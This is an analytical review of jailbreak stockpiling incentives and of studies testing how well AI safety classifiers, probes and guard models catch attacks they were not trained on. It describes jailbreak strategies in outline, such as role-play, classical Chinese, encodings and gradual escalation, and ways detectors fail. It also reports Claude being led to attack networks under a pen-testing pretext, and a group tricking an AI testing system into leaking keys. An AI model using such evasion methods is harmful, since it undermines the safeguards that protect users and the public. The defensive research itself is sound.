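A July 2026 blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, gives a simple model of why an attacker might save a jailbreak for later. AI models are becoming more capable, so a jailbreak that works next year could be worth more than one used today. But the jailbreak may no longer work by then, because someone else has reported it, the developer has improved its classifiers, or it doesn't carry over to newer models.

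Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let *t* be the number of months that model capability takes to double. The post assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a working jailbreak. If it is worth $100 today, it will be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *D* months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is therefore

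value of waiting = (1 + *D*/*t*) × 2^(−*D*/*h*)

The first factor is the growth in value, and the second is the chance that the jailbreak survives. An extra month of waiting raises the first by a proportion of about 1/(*t* + *D*) and lowers the second by about (ln 2)/*h*. The attacker should wait until these are equal, which gives

best delay = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

or zero if the result is negative. For *t*, the post uses 4.3 months, roughly the current doubling time for the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The results depend heavily on the half-life:

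| Half-life (months) | Best delay (months) | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 | 30.3 | 42% | 3.4 |

Waiting benefits an attacker only if the jailbreak's half-life is more than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the attacker's best choice is to wait 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. The post concludes that we may be overestimating current safeguards, because we see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal today.

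The best delay depends heavily on the assumption that value grows in equal steps. If value doubled whenever capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer, and one whose jailbreak had a shorter half-life would do best to use it immediately. If a model twice as capable as today's were good enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker would have no reason to wait longer than 4.3 months. The post acknowledges that the assumption could be wrong in either direction. This calculation is better evidence that holding back a jailbreak can make sense than of how long an attacker would do so.

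Attackers may also be less patient than those in the model. A propagandist trying to influence an election must act before the vote. Criminals need income in the meantime and may expect to be caught. If an attacker with a one-year half-life values money a year from now half as much as money today, the best delay falls from 13 months to a little over four. State agencies can probably wait longer than criminal gangs, so the model fits them better.

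In the model, each jailbreak is also used only once. In practice, someone could use one quietly on a few important tasks and keep it for later, which is attractive if careful use is unlikely to be noticed. This would reduce stockpiling, but it wouldn't help the developer much, because the quiet attacks would also be missing from the developer's records.

Finally, attackers have no reason to save an attack for later if developers don't fix the weaknesses they discover. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Spokesman-Review, which says that closing it could also stop companies from testing their own networks. The post makes a similar point about new models that remain vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, though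 it argues that safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are improving.

When developers repair a jailbreak soon after someone uses it, attackers lose more by using one, but the repair does nothing about the jailbreaks they are saving unless it happens to cover those too. Bug bounties and red-teaming can expose a jailbreak before anyone uses it for harm. In the model, this shortens the jailbreak's half-life, and if developers could get it below three months, the attacker would do best to use the jailbreak at once, which would at least give developers a chance to see it.

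No data confirm that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The post says it is reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are, by analogy with groups that stockpile software exploits. The Spokesman-Review says people hoard jailbreaks but gives no source. The post also suggests that some capable groups haven't started looking for jailbreaks because current models are too weak to be worth the trouble. This seems at least as plausible as stockpiling, since it requires no patience or secrecy. Like stockpiling, it would lead to stronger attacks as models improve.

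It is hard to tell from the September 2026 cases whether attackers are saving their best methods. Apart from one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none of the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its Claude Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may be saving their best methods for those models, but the models' stronger safeguards may also be working, or monitors may have missed the misuse. One Russian-speaking criminal group clearly wanted more capable models, and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude. But it didn't save its attack method for later. After tricking one AI company's automated testing system into revealing its access keys, it tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. A group that held its method back would be much less likely to appear in the report.

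## Tests of detectors on attack collections they were not trained on

Researchers can't test a detector on attacks that no one has recorded, but they can approximate this by keeping some known attacks out of its training data and testing it on those. Leaving out a whole collection is a better guide to how the detector will handle attacks from a new source than leaving out a random part of each collection, which mainly tests for memorisation.

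### Leaving out one collection at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same 18 public datasets, which contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some contain jailbreaks or plainly worded harmful requests. Others contain prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, or ordinary text such as emails from the energy company Enron. The detector was a linear probe that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message.

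For the easier test, Fomin pooled the prompts, split them at random into five parts, and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. For the harder test, known as leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin tested each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. The AUC fell to 0.912.

This drop in AUC means that the probe ranked the two prompts in a pair wrongly 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often. Three other open models gave similar or worse results. With Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest, the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

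Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each:

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
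| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will perform poorly on. Without training on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the probe caught 91% of it, but it caught only 43% of HarmBench, a similar collection. On one set of prompt injections, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

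Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which is closer to testing on a new family. Average accuracy fell by another 2.6 percentage points. Detection of plainly worded harmful requests dropped from 71% to 45%, since the probe could no longer train on HarmBench when tested on AdvBench, or the reverse. Detection of jailbreaks only fell from 71% to 70%, but this is weak evidence of generalization because the probe had probably seen jailbreaks in training. Some of the mixed datasets that apparently stayed in the training data contain them.

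Ready-made guards also do best on what their developers trained them to detect. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful conversations, caught 97% of the harmful requests but only 29% of the jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 3%. At the same false positive rate, Fomin's probe caught 64% and 56% on two datasets it was not trained on. Training on varied data seems to broaden coverage but reduce accuracy somewhat on the most familiar attacks.

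All of these tests use fixed sets of attacks. Fomin notes that a detector whose performance drops only slightly may still fail against attackers who adapt to it. The probes are also deliberately simple, so the size of their drop may not predict how much performance would drop for classifiers that large companies train on much more data.

### How a detector can learn where a prompt came from

The likely cause of the drop is that the probe learns to recognise datasets as well as attacks. This can happen without any mistake in the training procedure:

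1. Training gives weight to any feature that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones in the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.
2. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Every Enron prompt is an email, for example, and every one is harmless, so looking like an Enron email predicts the right label.
3. Features that identify a dataset are easy to find. Fomin trained a separate classifier to say which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.
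4. A random test sample comes from the same datasets, so these features still predict the right label and the detector gets an excellent score.
5. In prompts from a new source, the same features may be missing, or may point the wrong way.

The Enron emails may be an example of the last step. When Fomin left them out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17% of them, up from about 1%. Most of the emails still in the training data probably came from collections of prompt injections, so the probe may have learnt to associate emails with attacks.

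To look for these shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, which people can often interpret. Each feature has a weight in the detector. Its retention is

retention = lowest weight after leaving out any one dataset ÷ weight after training on all of them

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector and 0.1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.05, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. These shortcuts made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. These shares depend on the cut-off. For Llama, a stricter cut-off gives 14% and a looser one 56%.

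However, removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Other features seem to carry the same information. The explanation above is plausible but unproven, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, penalising the detector for using information that identifies the dataset, and deleting the activation directions that best identify it. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting directions raised detection on one set of prompt injections by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. The remedies probably helped little because the features that identify a dataset are often the same ones that make its prompts malicious. In a collection of attempts to extract a password, for example, the request for the password both identifies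 the dataset and makes the prompt malicious, so no method can remove one signal and keep the other.

### Ten guard models on newly written prompts

When somebody else has already trained a guard, a developer can't exclude a dataset from its training, but can write new prompts to test it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten open guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, fell by only 6.5 percentage points, and Young concludes that this model generalises best.

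These figures are misleading because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points, even though it detected no harmful prompts in either set.

The number of harmful prompts each guard caught can be calculated only as a range, because Young's totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard allowed.

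| Guard | Reported accuracy, public | Reported accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new | Harmless prompts misjudged, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
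| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after this correction. It caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points mostly disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also did about equally well on both, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and got a third of the harmless ones wrong, which isn't much better than chance. In 11% of its responses, it started to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. A small drop can mean that a detector has learnt something general or that it has learnt very little, so it isn't enough reason on its own to choose a guard.

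The three guards that did best on the public prompts lost the most on the new ones, as we would expect if they had overfitted. But the new prompts were also harder, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Most of the new prompts resemble ordinary professional or customer questions, and some are arguably harmless, so a guard may be right to allow them. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and in another a customer who has missed the deadline for a refund mentions a death in the family. Young reports that annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, but this only means they applied the same standard.

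Some developers may also have trained their guards on the public prompts, which Young suspects but can't demonstrate. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, since the margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 points either way and Qwen3Guard's score drops by more than 50. So the study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts doesn't carry over to requests in a professional style, but weaker evidence about why scores drop. It leaves out commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict this sort of testing.

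### The same request in a different form

Researchers can avoid the problem of harder prompts by changing only the form of a request. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, compared versions of the same harmful instruction in different languages, in one message or several, and as text or as pictures of text. They say that safety generalises over a change of form if, for every linked pair of inputs with the same meaning,

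safe response to one version ⇒ safe response to the other

Broomfield and colleagues produced six versions each of 4,136 harmful instructions, and 13 versions each, some with images, of another 500. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest of which were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changing only the form of an instruction changed how safely these models responded, so their safety training had not fully carried over even to versions with the same meaning.

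A model that couldn't decode a disguised request received the same score as one that refused it. Some of the apparently safe versions may therefore have been ones that the model failed to understand, and a more capable model could respond less safely to those. The models are also old, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of current systems.

The method suggests a defence. In one version, by Broomfield and colleagues, a language model first rewrites each input as a plain English instruction, and the guarded model then decides whether it would refuse that instruction. They report that this significantly increased refusals of harmful inputs without making the model refuse too many harmless ones. In effect, the rewriting turns an unfamiliar variant back into the kind of plain request that developers use in refusal training. The defence can work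 only if the rewriting model understands the disguise, and it doesn't help when the plain version of a request looks innocent.

### Training only on safe text

Another way to avoid overfitting to known attacks is to train a detector without any attacks. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that a detector trained to recognize normal requests can flag anything unusual, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

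The T3 system starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from three public datasets. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings end up close together. T3 draws a sphere around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of its nearest safe neighbours. It then checks whether a new prompt falls inside any of these spheres, and how many. It takes two more measurements from a sphere around the new prompt. T3 compares these measurements with those of typical safe prompts and flags the new prompt if its measurements are unusual enough.

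Ganguly and colleagues prove that if a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region that safe prompts occupy, then with enough safe examples, about that share will fall outside every sphere. The remaining 1 − α will pass this check, and T3 can catch them only if harmful prompts are common in parts of the region where safe ones are rare. If harmful and safe prompts are spread in the same way, none of the measurements can separate them.

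The researchers report the false positive rate at the threshold where T3 catches 95% of harmful prompts. On six collections of toxic text and hate speech, it ranged from 2% to 21%. On collections of harmful requests to AI models, the better of two versions of T3 had a rate of 16% for AdvBench, 45% for JailbreakBench and 59% for HarmBench. Most of the existing guards they tested had higher rates, though one version of Llama Guard had a rate of 36% on HarmBench. T3's 45% on JailbreakBench is about the refusal rate that made Anthropic's early prototype unsellable.

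Shortcuts may also partly explain the low rates on toxic text. The harmful prompts came from each test collection, while the safe ones came from the same kind of data as T3's training set. T3 could have separated many of them by recognising the source, much as Fomin's probe seems to have done. When Ganguly and colleagues took both kinds of text from one source, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers from Anthropic, T3 did little better than chance. They attribute this to the data, because many of the preferred answers contain profanity and differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. That explanation is reasonable, but it means this test doesn't rule out a shortcut in the other tests.

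Two of T3's measurements depend on distances to other prompts in the test batch, so T3 may detect hundreds of similar attacks in one batch more easily than a single strange attack in a day's ordinary traffic.

Developers who train a detector on safe text don't have to anticipate attacks, but they do have to collect examples of every legitimate use. On OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, T3's false positive rate was 22% to 25%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard.

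### Attacks published later

Leaving out a dataset only approximates facing a new attack, because the remaining training data can include attacks that appeared after the left-out ones, and some may be copies of them. A developer at the time would not have had those later attacks to train on. Researchers avoid this problem with a time-split test, in which they freeze a detector on a certain date and test it only on attacks published afterwards.

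Ganguly and colleagues tested T3, a detector trained on safe prompts from datasets published in 2023, against HILL, a 2025 jailbreak method that rewords harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 caught 95% of the HILL prompts with a false positive rate of 4.4%. That is a surprisingly good result against a method designed to look innocent, and it supports the view that new attacks often share detectable features.

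But the researchers hadn't frozen T3 before HILL appeared, and HILL is only one method. Its prompts may also share a style that makes them easy to recognise. A more convincing test would freeze a detector, run it on the new methods that appear over the next year or two, and count how many it catches at a false positive rate fixed in advance.

### Detection at a usable threshold

A detector with a high AUC on a family of attacks can still miss all of them at the false positive rate a developer can tolerate. Suppose that every attack in the family scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUC for that family is 0.94. A developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of 5% has to set the threshold above the scores of 95% of harmless prompts, and will catch none of these attacks.

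*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal state, using four small open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. For a family of attacks that add a specially chosen ending to a request, MTK had an AUC of 0.92 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

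These experiments also give some idea of how well detectors work on new jailbreak families. The researchers trained a linear probe on collections of harmful requests that included no examples of the twelve jailbreak families. With a target of 5% false positives, the probe caught between 40% and 71% of jailbreaks, averaged over the families, depending on the model. With a target of 1%, which is still high by the standard of Anthropic's later classifiers, it caught between 19% and 42%. What the probe learnt from plain requests therefore carried over to jailbreaks to some extent, but not well enough to rely on.

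A detector's threshold can also overfit. Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold to flag about 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. On Llama-2, MTK then caught 97% of jailbreaks on average, but it also flagged 24% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts lowered the false positive rate to about 5%, but average detection fell to 57%. Fomin found that the best threshold for the probe also varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73. A developer with plenty of real traffic can set a sensible threshold for harmless prompts, but has no data on attacks that haven't happened yet.

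MTK's results also depend partly on chance. It uses a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. When the researchers drew new banks at random and kept everything else fixed, detection of the attacks with added endings on Mistral, another of the chat models, varied from 0% to 100%. They also repeated the whole evaluation with 50 random settings. The settings in MTK's public release had the best average AUC on three of the models and the second best on the fourth, so the published figures are near the top of what MTK can achieve. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the released settings rank so high.

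A combination of detectors might do better. A simple filter that flags improbable word sequences caught every attack with an added ending on three of the four models, including two where MTK caught hardly any. But it caught few fluent attacks, and its average detection rate across all the families was only 12% to 25%. Attackers in these tests also could not adapt to any of the defences.

Finally, they tried to repair MTK's weakness by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with examples that resembled the missed family of attacks. They tested on different prompts and reset the threshold after each change. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary harmful requests made almost no difference, so the new examples caused both changes. On Mistral,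 the repair lowered detection of the targeted family from 44% to 32% and average detection of the others from 47% to under 10%.

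## How far a patch reaches beyond the attack that prompted it

The repair to MTK replaced some of its reference prompts. Developers more often retrain a classifier, and they may have only one example of the new attack. Researchers have measured how well such retraining works against repeats and variants of that attack, and there is some evidence about how well it works against new attack families.

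### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues tested how much a defence can learn from very few attacks. They ran six published attack strategies against GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, an early version of Meta's classifier, checked the input to each model. They gave the defence a few successful attacks of each kind, in some runs only one, and then tested it on new ones. Some of the new attacks used the same form of the strategy as the training examples, and others used a modified form. The harmful requests in the training attacks differed from those in the test attacks, so the defence couldn't do well by memorising topics.

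| Strategy the defence had seen | Modified form in the harder test |
|---|---|
| A second language model rewrites the request until it works | The same, with some words translated or misspelled |
| A request inside a coding or table-filling task | A request inside a paragraph-completion task |
| An instruction to give a warning in place of a refusal | The same, with a further instruction about how to begin the answer |
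| A long list of examples in which a model complies | A longer list |
| A conversation that moves gradually towards the harmful request | The same, with the user's messages in code |
| A request in one of two codes | A request in a third code |

A language model then wrote about 1,000 look-alikes of the observed attacks for each strategy. Besides the two uses of them described earlier, retraining the input classifier and blocking text patterns, Peng and colleagues tried three others:

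- Convert prompts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and train a simple classifier on those.
- Show the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt, as examples.
- Add a short reminder of the model's principles to each prompt, worded to defeat a similar known attack.

Retraining the input classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on repeats and more than 15-fold on variants. Text patterns cut the rate more than 15-fold on repeats but lost much more of their effect on variants.

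Suppose the original attack and the variant each worked half the time before the patch. After a 240-fold cut, the original would work about 0.2% of the time, and after a 15-fold cut, the variant would work about 3% of the time. Someone making independent attempts would need nearly 500 tries on average to succeed once with the original, but only about 30 with the variant. Making 30 tries is easy unless the developer also suspends accounts that keep triggering the classifier.

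The attack success rate against the retrained classifier, averaged over repeats and variants together, fell from 12% without look-alikes to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the training sets the same size by repeating the original attacks, so the gain came from the variety of examples rather than their number.

A classifier trained on one example can learn almost anything about it, including its topic or a distinctive phrase. The look-alikes change the topic and much of the wording but keep the strategy, so the strategy becomes the most reliable sign of an attack. A text pattern can only match wording, which is what attackers can change most easily. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often when the most capable model tested wrote the look-alikes than when the weakest did, although the improvement from weaker to stronger models was uneven.

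### What happens to harmless requests

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase, partly because the researchers reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been.

This test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to WildChat. Ordinary conversations also include few prompts that look like these attacks, so the refusal rate on WildChat would barely have risen even if the classifier had learnt to block everything written in a certain code.

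A patch may block the form of an attack as well as its harmful content, because some of the look-alikes a language model wrote to imitate the attack were harmless. In one case, the model was supposed to write an encoded request for help with breaking into a network, but produced a muddled question about secure access. A classifier trained on many such examples will learn to block any encoded message. That does little harm if hardly any honest users encode their messages, but blocking every role-play would annoy a lot of people.

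### No test on a seventh strategy

All of Peng and colleagues' harder attacks were variants of strategies that the defence had already seen, and one, a longer list of examples, barely differed from the original. They did not train the defence on five strategies and test it on the sixth, which would have been closer to testing it on a new family. The 15-fold figure therefore doesn't show whether defences carry over to new families, which is the main disagreement.

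They also say that fast repair works best when each successful attack does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer can then close the gap before much damage is done. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, the repair comes too late. They also warn that attackers who know how the repair system works may design attacks that exploit it.

### Six patches to a guard in commercial use

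Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a similar system that updates a small guard model sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. They tested each version of the guard on threats that only later updates covered, so their results show how well a patch works against attacks it wasn't made for.

The paper describes six updates made between April and June 2026. Three dealt with jailbreak techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, wrapping it in role-play, and disguising it with mathematical symbols. The other three added topics the guard didn't yet cover: false claims about which country owns a territory, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling.

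An update to deal with a jailbreak technique works as follows:

1. Staff confirm that the guard is missing something and supply at least 30 examples.
2. A language model works out the rules of the technique and applies them to plain requests from a large stock, covering ten categories of harm. About half of the roughly 4,000 new prompts are harmless, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese as a crime.
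3. The system keeps every new prompt that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and a fraction of the rest.
4. It retrains the guard from the original base model on everything it has kept so far, so that the guard doesn't forget earlier threats.

The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours.

Ming and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms:

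F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + harmless prompts flagged)

A guard that catches 80 of 100 attacks and wrongly flags 20 harmless prompts scores 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. Classical Chinese was the subject of the first update, which raised its score from 72.7% to 96.7%. The other five threats had to wait, so their scores changed in two stages:

| Threat | Before any update | After updates for other threats only | After its own update |
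|---|---|---|---|
| False territorial claims | 21.6% | 24.6% (1 update) | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0% | 70.0% (2 updates) | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% (3 updates) | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% (4 updates) | 98.4% |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% (5 updates) | 97.0% |

Updates for other threats account for only 4% to 27% of each threat's total improvement. The scores in the last column are high partly because the system only releases versions that score at least 95% on the new threat. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats in this period, which is a better measure of its reliability. Staff had to take over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little written material online, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages.

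The score for mathematical symbols rose the most from updates for other attacks, by nearly 11 points, but little of this gain seems to come from similarities between jailbreaks. The update for classical Chinese, another disguise, left the score at about 57%. The biggest single gain, of more than five points, followed the update for false territorial claims, which involve no disguise. Some of the rise may also be due to chance. On a second set of prompts, built from a published attack of the same kind, the score varied between 71% and 78% over the same five updates, with no clear trend.

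This evidence therefore only weakly supports Anthropic's expectation that repairs will add up to protection against novel attacks. Sangfor's guard is far smaller than anything Anthropic is likely to use and received only six updates, so larger systems may do better.

### Patches that reach the same technique elsewhere

The guard does much better against new versions of a technique it has learnt about. Ming and colleagues reproduced one published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques and kept all three attacks out of training. The update for classical Chinese raised the score on the published classical-Chinese attack from 75% to 94%, and the update for mathematical symbols raised the score on the published mathematical-symbols attack from 77% to 92%. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' results for variants, and the test is harder because other researchers had designed the attacks.

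A patch can also help by making a guard flag fewer harmless prompts. Before any updates, the guard caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After the role-play update, it caught about 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged under 2% of the harmless ones. Almost all of the improvement came from learning what not to block. Peng and colleagues' look-alikes were less suited to teaching this because they were all meant to be attacks.

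One result looks like statistical overfitting. In the role-play update, the system added a second stage of training focused on examples the guard still got wrong. This stage raised the scores on all five threats the guard had trained on by one to five points, but lowered the score on mathematical symbols, a threat it had not yet seen, from 73% to 69%. In the only other update that used this stage, the score on an unseen threat rose from 69% to 71%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the drop could be chance. Still, developers who tested the patch only against known attacks would have considered the extra training a clear success.

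All of this comes from people who work with or for the company that sells the guard, and they chose which six of the 15 threats to describe. They have published their test sets, so others can at least check the scores of rival guards.

### When attacks change gradually

How far a patch has to reach depends on how quickly attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with jailbreaks that people posted online between February and December 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained only on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

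At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained every week missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for one that was not retrained. Each week the detector labelled the latest prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it as though those labels were correct. Having people label every prompt instead gave the same result.

A detector can learn from its own labels because each new jailbreak is usually close to an older one. The detector recognises the new version, adds it to the training data, and can then better recognise the next version, which may be too different from the original for the old detector to catch. Over many small changes, the detector can learn to catch attacks very different from the original. But if an attack changes too much at once, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail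 when a completely new technique appears.

The data probably understate the drift that determined attackers would cause. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 texts, each combined with many harmful requests, so a typical text appears about 40 times. The researchers chose how often to use each text based on votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, to imitate users who pick whatever is popular or trending. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. This is a reasonable model of people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and the results against them are encouraging.

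### Spotting the attack that needs a patch

When a new attack differs more from the one that prompted the patch, somebody has to notice the new technique before the safeguard can be updated to catch it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to automate this step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They first showed that Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the same requests were disguised in three different ways.

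Yang and colleagues' own guard is a much smaller model that looks for unusual prompts. It measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of typical safe prompts and typical unsafe ones, allowing for how much each group varies. If the prompt is far from both, the guard treats it as a possible new attack and updates itself. It identified jailbreaks it had not seen with an F1 score of 96% and needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, though one attack took 38. However, the guard had already learned what unusual prompts look like from a separate set of jailbreaks, so these results don't show how it would perform without any earlier exposure to jailbreaks.

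This approach depends on attacks looking unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on false territorial claims and on misinformation about physical dangers, its detector flagged none of the prompts, so the guard never updated. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts. Ming and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but we would expect this failure because a false statement about a border is an ordinary sentence, with nothing in its wording to show that the attack is new.

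Sangfor's system also searches for unusual prompts, though it compares their meaning with that of its training data and alerts staff only when at least 30 similar ones have accumulated. This threshold keeps staff from wasting time on oddities, but a skilled attacker who sends five prompts would never trigger an alert. According to Ming and colleagues, the company mostly learns about missing topics from its customers.

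### Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

Patches would reach much further if jailbreaks that look different worked in the same way inside the model. Much of the evidence that they do comes from steering, or changing a model's activations while it answers. Researchers compare the activations for a jailbreak with those for the same request in plain words and average the differences to get a direction. They then subtract that direction from the model's activations.

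On several small chat models, an activation direction derived from one type of jailbreak also helped to prevent other types. The jailbreaks tended to make the model represent a request as less harmful, which may partly explain why one correction works on several of them. But the jailbreaks that had the largest effect on this weren't always the most successful.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They then trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed.

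When the test included the same attack methods as the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model, and over 80% of the time on three of them. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left one at a time out of the training data. On the attack left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model's probes worked fairly well on attacks left out of training. Kirch and colleagues describe this model as lacking safety training, so perhaps attacks on it don't need to work in many different ways.

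They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned a shortcut, like those that detectors learn from datasets. Success rates varied greatly between methods. On one of the Llama models, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best 40%. A probe could do quite well by recognising the method and learning how often it works, but this would be useless on a method it had never seen.

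Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer models. Pushing activations towards what a probe associated with jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate at which models complied with harmful requests, and pushing the other way reduced it about as much as extra safety training did. These tests used plain requests with no jailbreak, so the probes must have learnt something about compliance itself, as well as any shortcuts.

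The results conflict less than they seem to. The steering experiments test whether one correction can restore refusal after different attacks, while Kirch and colleagues' held-out tests examine whether the same features predict the success of different attacks. One correction could work even if jailbreaks weaken refusal in many different ways. A classifier also doesn't have to predict whether a jailbreak will work, only detect that the user is asking for something forbidden, and the probe that Tehabsim and colleagues trained on plain harmful requests did catch a fair share of jailbreaks.

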